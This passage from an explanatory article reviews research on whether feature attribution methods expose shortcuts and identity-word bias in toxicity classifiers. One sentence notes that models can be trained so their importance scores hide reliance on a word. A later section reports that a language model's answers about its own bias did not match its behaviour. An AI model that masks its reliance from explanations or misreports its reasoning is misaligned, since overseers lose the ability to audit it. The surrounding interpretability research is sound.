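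Suppressors may not be the main source of misleading scores. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs. In one training set, a watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another it appeared on half of each, and in a third it was absent. The networks trained on the first set relied on the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where it was no longer informative. Yet five scoring methods highlighted the watermark for all the networks, including those trained without it. The watermark's presence in the test image explained over 45% of the variation in its relative score, while its role in training explained at most 3%.

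Words don't have bright edges as these images did, but some of the same methods multiply a gradient by the size of the input. A word with an unusually large embedding could therefore get a high score even if the network is not especially sensitive to it.

### How a score can make "you" look toxic

Shapley values can give "you" a toxic score even when the classifier ignores the word, depending on how they fill in missing words. Conditional (also called observational) Shapley values fill them in as they occur in comments that share the known words, while interventional Shapley values fill them in from all comments.

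In the invented data, the slur occurs in 10% of all comments but in 22.9% of those with "you". The classifier that uses only the slur has the following expected outputs for a comment with both words.

| Known words | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| "You" | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| [slur] | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With the conditional method, "you" adds 0.09 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.045. The slur's value is 0.585, the average of 0.63 and 0.54. With the interventional method, "you" gets 0 and the slur gets 0.63.

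"You" also gets a conditional value of 0.045 in a comment without the slur, such as "thank you". Learning that the comment contains "you" raises the expected output by 0.09, and then learning that it has no slur lowers the output to 0.10. If the absence of the slur comes first, "you" adds nothing. If a developer averaged the conditional values over all comments with "you", the result would suggest that the word consistently raises the output, but deleting it would not change any prediction.

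### The dispute over conditional and interventional values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional method. Their example is a model that returns x₁, applied to data in which x₁ and x₂ are always equal and take the values 0 and 1 equally often. When both are 1, the conditional method gives x₂ a value of 0.25, although the model never uses x₂.

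Janzing and colleagues argue from causality that only the inputs a classifier receives cause its output, whatever leads people to use "you" and a slur together. To find the effect of one input, one should therefore set it to a value and let the others vary as they usually do. A comment that contains "you" is more likely to contain a slur, but adding "you" to the classifier's input does not make a slur more likely to be there. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used interventional ones as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was already correct, and they wanted to stop others from trying to improve it.

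The main objection to the interventional method is that it tests the model on inputs that never occur. Suppose the slur appeared only in comments that also contain "you", with both words as common as before. One classifier outputs 0.8 for any comment with the slur, and a second does so only if "you" is also present. Otherwise both output 0.1. They agree on every real comment, and the conditional method gives "you" a score of 0.065 in both. The interventional method gives it 0 in the first and about 0.23 in the second, because it also tests the slur without "you". This difference is useful to a developer, because the classifiers will disagree on any new comment that contains the slur without "you", though someone who cares only about comments like those in the dataset may see it as an artefact.

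Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers would default, and then set the features with the highest scores to their average values. Predicted risk fell much further when they picked the features by interventional score. But in a linear model, a feature's interventional score is exactly the change this test measures, so the result was close to guaranteed.

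In their second example, the researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso, which tends to pick only a few features from each correlated group. Conditional scores identified more of the 40 genes than interventional scores did, because they also gave credit to correlated genes the lasso had skipped. Interventional scores did about as well when the researchers replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which itself spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional scores took six hours.

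Conditional scores can also reveal that a model uses a substitute for a feature it doesn't have. Chen and colleagues fitted a mortality model without body mass index, and the index still got a conditional score because it correlates with waist size and other features in the model. Similarly, if developers blank out "gay" and the classifier reacts to the words around it, a conditional score for "gay" can show that comments with the word still get higher toxicity ratings, but not which words are responsible.

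*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position. It uses assumptions about how the features cause each other to divide a feature's effect into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other features. This makes sense for features such as age and blood pressure, but the causal direction between "you" and a slur is less clear. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the choice of method as still controversial. For the narrower question of whether a classifier relies on "you", Janzing and colleagues have the better argument, because a score for a word that the classifier ignores can only mislead.

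### Why a low score does not clear a word

When an association is spread over several words, as BERT's association with "gay" seemed to be, each word can have a low importance score. Suppose "gay", "lesbian", "pride" and "marriage" each have a weight of 0.3 in a logistic regression with a constant of −2.2. The model gives a harmless comment a toxicity score of 10% if it contains none of these words and 27% if it contains all four. Deleting "gay" from the second comment lowers its toxicity score only to 21%, so "gay" has an importance score of less than 6 points, although the four words together wrongly add 17. A lasso could instead put the whole weight on "pride" and give "gay" an importance score of zero.

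A word's effects can also cancel out in the calculation. Consider a network with the following outputs.

| Text | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| "You" | −1 |
| [slur] | 2 |
| "You" and [slur] | 3 |

This network has learned to treat "you" as friendly by itself and hostile next to a slur. If missing words are left out of the input, "you" changes the output by −1 when it is added first and by +1 when it is added after the slur. The Shapley value averages these changes, so "you" gets a score of zero in the insult, even though deleting it would lower the output from 3 to 2.

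Developers can train a model so that its importance scores hide its reliance on a word without changing its predictions. *Metabolic Saliency as KL-Divergence Estimator*, a paper on stock-market risk, makes this point about SHAP and LIME.

### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that the gap between a score and a model's behaviour is a general problem for methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output, or average output, at the baseline. A method is linear if it treats each feature separately whenever the model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature.

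Suppose a single feature has a value of 1 and a baseline of 0, and a developer wants to know what happens if the value changes by up to 0.1.

| Model | f(0) | f(0.9) | f(1) | f(1.1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat near 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rising near 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Falling near 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for all three models. Changing only f(0) would change each model's score without affecting its behaviour near 1. The developer therefore can't tell from the score whether a small increase in the input would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

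The theorem applies to any rule that uses the score to decide whether a model is sensitive to the feature. Such a rule has a lowest probability, over all the models in question, of correctly identifying a sensitive model, and a lowest probability of correctly identifying an insensitive one. These two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, which a coin flip already achieves with 0.5 and 0.5.

This holds only if three conditions are met. The feature must be continuous or take more than a few values. The baseline must reach outside the range of changes the developer is asking about. The model family must be rich enough to include piecewise linear functions like those in the table. Ordinary neural networks meet this last condition, but linear classifiers do not, so the result does not apply to them.

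The theorem doesn't directly cover SHAP scores computed by deleting words, because a word that is either present or absent doesn't meet the first condition. It can apply to integrated gradients on embeddings, which are continuous, but developers rarely ask what happens when one number in an embedding changes slightly. A similar failure can occur with whole words, as in the network that treats "you" on its own as friendly.

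The theorem also concerns worst-case guarantees, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons not to assume that scores are more reliable for the networks people actually train. They proved that, for a simple family of curves with randomly chosen shapes, the sign of the score disagrees with the true direction of the effect between a quarter and half of the time. In experiments with trained networks, SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in most cases, though none of the data were text.

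Some questions still have reliable answers. The gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change, and in a linear model the usual methods recover a feature's effect. For larger changes, one can run the model repeatedly with different values. If the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, n randomly chosen values within a distance δ detect a change of at least ε with probability

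1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs detect the change 92% of the time. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

For a single word in a single comment, occlusion needs only two runs. To find out whether "you" works together with another word, one can also delete the other word, then both, and compute

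f(comment) − f(without "you") − f(without the other word) + f(without both).

For the network that treats "you" as friendly by itself, this is 3 − 2 − (−1) + 0 = 2. The effect of "you" is 2 points higher with the slur than without it, even though its Shapley value is zero. Checking "you" against each of the other 19 words in a 20-word comment takes 40 runs and would still miss effects that depend on three or more words.

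## How well importance scores find known and planted shortcuts

An impossibility theorem describes the worst case. To learn how well importance scores find shortcuts in ordinary classifiers, researchers need classifiers whose shortcuts they already know. They either plant a shortcut in the training data or study one that earlier work found, such as reliance on identity terms.

### Planting a shortcut in toxicity data

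Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in two sets of film reviews and in the Wikipedia toxicity comments. They invented tokens that occurred nowhere in the original texts, inserted them into copies of randomly chosen examples, and let the tokens decide the label, whatever the rest of the text was like. The copies made each dataset 20% larger. There were three kinds of shortcut:

- Single token: one invented token makes a comment toxic and another makes it harmless.
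- Token in context: the same two tokens decide the label, but only if a third token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and the one that comes first decides the label.

For the second and third kinds of shortcut, they also scattered tokens through ordinary comments without changing the labels, so that no token predicted the label by itself. The token-in-context shortcut resembles a word that is insulting only when it appears with "you".

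After training on the mixed data, a bidirectional LSTM and BERT each got at least 99.7% right on test sets in which every text contained a shortcut. The same networks trained on the original data got 50%. Nothing else in those texts could predict the label, so the first classifiers must have relied on the planted tokens. Training on the mixed data hardly changed accuracy on ordinary comments.

The researchers then ranked the words in each test comment by importance score and used two measures. Precision is the share of the shortcut's tokens that rank at the top, meaning first place for a single-token shortcut and the first two places for the other kinds. Mean rank is how far down the ranking you have to read, on average, to find all of the shortcut's tokens. Its best possible value is 1 for a single token and 2 for a pair. The table gives the precision on the toxicity comments.

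| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered | BERT, single | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
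| LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

No method did well on both networks. The L2 norm of the gradient was almost perfect for BERT, but on the LSTM, when a single token fully determined the label, it ranked that token first only 37% of the time. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline did well on the LSTM but poorly on BERT. On BERT, they did no better than gradient times input, which takes a fraction of the computation, and raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference.

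Small choices in how the scores were computed greatly affected the results. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient instead of taking the L2 norm cut precision to between 0.41 and 0.45 and raised the mean rank from 1 or 2 to between 48 and 72. With the mask token as the baseline, taking integrated gradients of the probability p instead of the sum z lowered all three of BERT's precision scores to below 0.30.

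LIME with 3,000 copies always found the single token in both networks. For the token in context in BERT, however, it had a precision of 0.59 and a mean rank of 77, so it usually ranked one of the two tokens near the top and the other far down the list. If "you" matters only next to an insult, a developer could see the insult on the list and miss "you". The precision score doesn't show which of the two tokens LIME ranked low.

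This is relevant to the 2020 student study, which trained the same type of LSTM on comments from the same source. The tie between "you" and a slur could easily be an artefact of the method if the students used gradient norms, but is more trustworthy if they used integrated gradients with a zero baseline.

The test is easy in some respects, because the planted tokens are unambiguous and decide the label by themselves. Bastings and colleagues also trained only one network per setting and measured precision only on classifiers that used the shortcut. A method that gave every rare token a high score would have done well, so the results provide little evidence about false alarms.

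### A shortcut that nobody planted

Some film reviews on IMDB contain a numerical rating, such as "8/10", and classifiers learn to use it. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 that contained a rating. Removing the rating changed 9% of the predictions. Replacing it with 10 minus the rating changed 34%.

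Gradients placed a number from 1 to 10 among the five highest-scoring tokens in 64% of the reviews, and integrated gradients did so in 78%, compared with 1.7% for a random ranking. The rating therefore scored highly in many reviews where removing it would not have changed the decision. These high scores aren't errors, because a rating can push the output in one direction without determining the decision.

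Pezeshkpour and colleagues also identified the training examples that most influenced a prediction and scored the words in them. This can expose a pattern that the test comment doesn't contain. In their illustration, a classifier wrongly flags a friendly tweet, and a possible reason is the "!" highlighted in the training example "shut up!". The best version of this method found the rating in 99% of the reviews and the worst found it in 48%, so the result again depended on the settings. On a hate speech dataset of tweets, word scores pointed to two previously unreported shortcuts, involving punctuation and particular tokens.

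By contrast, when Pezeshkpour and colleagues ranked the words in the training data by the z-score of Gardner and colleagues, no rating reached the top five. Pezeshkpour and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven because all their test reviews contained the shortcut. They consider finding such a test set the hardest part of the procedure. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut can't choose examples that contain it.

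### When the user does not know what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with images. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) in one class. They counted a network as relying on the signal if adding it to images from other classes made the network assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if the figure was below 10% for every signal.

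They compared heatmaps, which are importance scores for pixels, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The ideal heatmap for a network that relies on the tag highlights only the tag. The next table shows how similar the real heatmaps were to this ideal when the tag was in the image. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, and guided backpropagation is a modified gradient.

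| Method | Hands, network uses tag | Hands, normal network | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the network used it, but also highlighted it considerably when the network ignored it. For dogs, the gradient heatmaps of the normal network were even closer to the ideal than those of the network with the shortcut. A user looking at the normal network's heatmaps would probably have wrongly suspected a shortcut. No method was reliable for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

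If the user doesn't know about the tag, the images at hand may not contain it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the two kinds of network on ordinary images. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the two networks' heatmaps was 0.32 to 0.42, which is fairly low on the researchers' own scale, so the shortcut did change the heatmaps. But a developer usually has only one network and can't make this comparison, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

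They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One of two groups knew about the possible shortcuts. In the uninformed group, the median rating for a classifier with a shortcut was 4 when people saw only its predictions and 3 when they also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. The heatmaps evidently caused some doubt, but a rating of 3 is not a rejection. Informed users who saw the heatmaps also gave a median rating of 3. The median fell to 2 only among informed users of a different method, which tests whether a network relies on a concept that someone has specified in advance.

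An earlier image study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), had a similar result. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps didn't highlight what they expected, but were still unsure whether to recommend the classifier.

Part of this carries over to text. A hospital tag is much like a single word, and a blurred background is like a comment's length or tone, which no list of words can show. But how serious the missing-tag problem is depends on how common the word is. Any sample of 200 comments will contain "you" many times. "Gay" appeared in 0.5% of the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues used, so a sample of that size would have about one comment containing it, and perhaps none containing the name of a smaller group.

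### Information in the scores that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that the similarity index is hard to interpret and can't compare different kinds of explanation. They replaced the human user with a second classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested whether it could identify the kind of each remaining network from a single explanation. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on these 60 networks, and guessing would give 0.5.

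The images showed simple geometric shapes, with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the planted signal. With integrated gradients, the second classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset and at least 98.7% of the time on the other. On the second dataset, it was almost as accurate for images that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the class associated with it. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in the heatmaps for those images to suggest that the network relied on the signal.

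So the scores can contain information about a shortcut even when people can't find it. This is compatible with the results of Adebayo and colleagues, whose heatmaps also differed on ordinary images. Developers can't yet use the method to find an unknown shortcut, because training the second classifier requires dozens of networks built with the shortcut and dozens built without it, and building them requires knowing what the shortcut is. The method would be more useful if a classifier trained on some shortcuts could recognise others, which this experiment did not test.

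### Identity words in hate speech detection

The largest test on toxicity data, in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), started from a list of suspected shortcuts. It applied 16 variants of importance scores to models that detect hate speech in Civil Comments and a second Jigsaw dataset. The test used comments that mention a race, gender or religion, but excluded those with slurs because a slur is legitimate evidence of toxicity.

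For each comment, they replaced the identity words with those of another group and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed, which they called individual unfairness. They then calculated the correlation, across comments, between individual unfairness and the largest absolute importance score among the comment's identity words. The table shows some of the results for race in Civil Comments. Qwen3-4B is a small language model that they simply asked whether each comment was toxic. "Averaged" means the method takes the mean over the numbers in an embedding instead of the L2 norm.

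| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 norm | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Gradient times input, averaged | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
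| Gradient, averaged | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Occlusion and most of the L2 methods were the most reliable across models and types of bias. The gap between L2 norms and averages matches what Bastings and colleagues found for planted tokens in BERT.

Occlusion has an advantage in this test because individual unfairness is calculated in almost the same way, except that the identity word is replaced instead of removed. The correlations for Qwen3-4B are also modest, since a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about 10% of the variation in unfairness. These scores can help a developer decide which comments to check first, but many biased predictions would still be far down the list.

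The list of identity words doesn't have to be complete. For gender, Wang and colleagues scored only five pronouns, such as "he" and "her", but measured unfairness with 222 words for each gender, and the results hardly changed.

A method's general faithfulness was a poor guide to how well its scores tracked unfairness. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness by masking the highest-scoring words and seeing how much the prediction changed. DecompX, a method that tracks each word's contribution through the layers of a network, came first on BERT by this measure, but its correlation with unfairness was only 0.40. A method can rank most of a comment's words well and still give inaccurate scores to the few identity words that matter here.

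### Choosing the fairer model

A developer might also hope to choose among classifiers by picking the one with the lowest scores on identity words. Wang and colleagues tried this with seven versions of BERT, six of them trained with bias-reduction methods, and with four ways of prompting each language model. They ranked the versions by average score on up to 500 comments, then checked the ranking against individual unfairness on a separate test set.

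None of the methods ranked the versions reliably, and some did well for one type of bias but badly for another. Measuring individual unfairness directly on the first set of comments worked better. For the language models it gave the correct order, although this is limited evidence because there were only four versions. The direct measure also often takes less compute, since it only requires running the model again with the identity words swapped, whereas occlusion took more than four seconds per comment on Qwen3-4B.

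Wang and colleagues suggest that training against bias changes how a model's scores are distributed, so the same score can mean different things in two models. A higher score for "Muslim" in one comment than in another is useful evidence if both scores come from the same model, but may not be if they come from different models. This also applies to the 2020 importance plots, where "you" could score higher in one classifier than in another without having more influence on its decisions.

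### Using the scores to train a better classifier

Developers can also add importance scores to the training objective. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on posts from the social network Gab and penalized the squared scores of 25 identity terms. They computed the scores with a form of occlusion that also varies the neighbouring words. With a strong penalty, the classifier's accuracy on harmless New York Times articles rose from 77.8% to 90.1%, while F1 on Gab fell from 67.9 to 66.7. Deleting the terms instead gave nearly the same accuracy on the articles but lowered F1 to 63.4.

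Wang and colleagues extended this approach to more scoring methods and types of bias, and set the penalty's strength by balancing accuracy against fairness. The most consistent benefit was a smaller gap between groups in the share of toxic comments the classifier missed. With one version of integrated gradients, for example, the gap between comments about Black and white people shrank from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%.

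But the gap in false positives grew from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even when the researchers tuned the penalty for that measure. This matters for a word like "gay", because the main complaint is that the classifier flags harmless comments containing it. A penalty on importance scores can therefore reduce one kind of unfairness while increasing another.

Training against the scores could also remove signs of bias from them without removing the bias from the model. Wang and colleagues repeated the bias detection test on BERT models that they had trained this way. Occlusion and most L2 methods still worked. Attention became much less informative, particularly in models trained with a penalty on attention. After such training, it is therefore safest to check for bias with a method that the training didn't use.

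### Asking a language model for its reasons

With a language model, one can ask directly whether bias influenced its answer. Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B this after each of 4,000 decisions about comments that mention race, and it answered yes in 86 cases. Swapping the identity words changed the probability by an average of only 0.07 percentage points in those cases, compared with 2.59 points in the rest, so the yes answers did not identify the comments where those words had the most influence.

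Asking the model to name the five words that had influenced it most worked better. The average change was 3.55 points when the list included an identity word and 1.49 points when it didn't. Importance scores separated the comments much more sharply. The average change was 5.02 points in the half of the comments with the highest gradient scores on identity words and 0.09 points in the other half.

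The researchers also had GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from OpenAI, judge Qwen's decisions. It answered the direct question better than Qwen did but still did worse than the gradient scores. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because GPT-OSS-120B could read only the comment and the decision, while the gradients come from inside Qwen. Both models are also much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the result may not hold for them.

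### Whether scores help people judge toxicity predictions

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, tested importance scores on 480 crowd-workers. Each worker read 48 Wikipedia comments and guessed what share of other people had found each one toxic, choosing from four ranges. Some workers also saw a neural classifier's prediction, and some saw the words it relied on, highlighted in red. They deliberately included many comments that the classifier got wrong, because explanations can only improve on a classifier by helping people overrule its mistakes. The classifier chose the right range for 38% of the comments in the study.

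| What workers saw besides the comment | Accuracy | False negatives | False positives | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |
| Prediction and keyword highlights | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.9 |

The highlights did not make people more accurate, whether or not they saw the prediction. The study was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of five percentage points. People followed the classifier about as often with highlights as without them, whether it was right or wrong.

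With highlights alone, people missed more toxic comments and wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones, probably because they paid less attention to text that wasn't highlighted. The classifier highlighted little or nothing in comments it classified as harmless, and people seldom questioned the lack of highlights. The only clear benefit of highlights was that they cancelled out the extra time people needed to consider a prediction.

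The keyword highlights came from the weights of a logistic regression, the same kind of score that made "you" look toxic in 2020. Neither these highlights nor the neural network's helped. Carton and colleagues suggest that people can already see which words might be offensive but have difficulty predicting how others will react to them.

Their workers were not trained moderators, and they were asked to judge comments, not to find a fault in the classifier. Explanations may help professionals in other ways. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024) reports that structured explanations made 25 Snapchat moderators faster, though such explanations contain more than highlighted words.

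Wang and colleagues ran a small test that comes closer to looking for shortcuts. Six people saw importance scores for 48 correct predictions on comments about race and rated how much each prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. Their ratings correlated with individual unfairness at 0.43 when they saw absolute occlusion scores and at 0.40 when they saw attention scores. The correlation was only 0.12 with the L2 norm of gradient times input, although people found those scores easiest to interpret. No comparison group rated the predictions without scores, so it is unclear how much the occlusion and attention scores helped.

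### Why the studies reach different results

The studies differ most in how much the user knows beforehand. Wang and colleagues asked how high a particular set of words scored in each comment. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether people would notice something they had no reason to expect, which is much harder. The word "you" was unexpected when it appeared on a plot in 2020, but a developer who reads about it today can test it directly.

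Planted shortcuts also make ranking easier. An invented token that decides the label should rank first, so any lower rank is an error. In a real insult, a faithful ranking should put the slur above "you", even if the classifier gives "you" more weight than it should. Natural shortcuts are often weaker too. For example, 9% of decisions depended on the presence of a rating. A method that finds every planted token may still rank "you" in the middle of the list.

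The evidence on false alarms comes mainly from images, since the experiment with planted tokens didn't check for them. Developers could test for false alarms on their own classifier by inserting an invented token equally often into toxic and harmless comments, retraining, confirming that the token doesn't affect the predictions, and seeing how high it ranks. If it regularly ranks near the top, a high rank for "you" from the same method is weak evidence that the classifier relies on that word.
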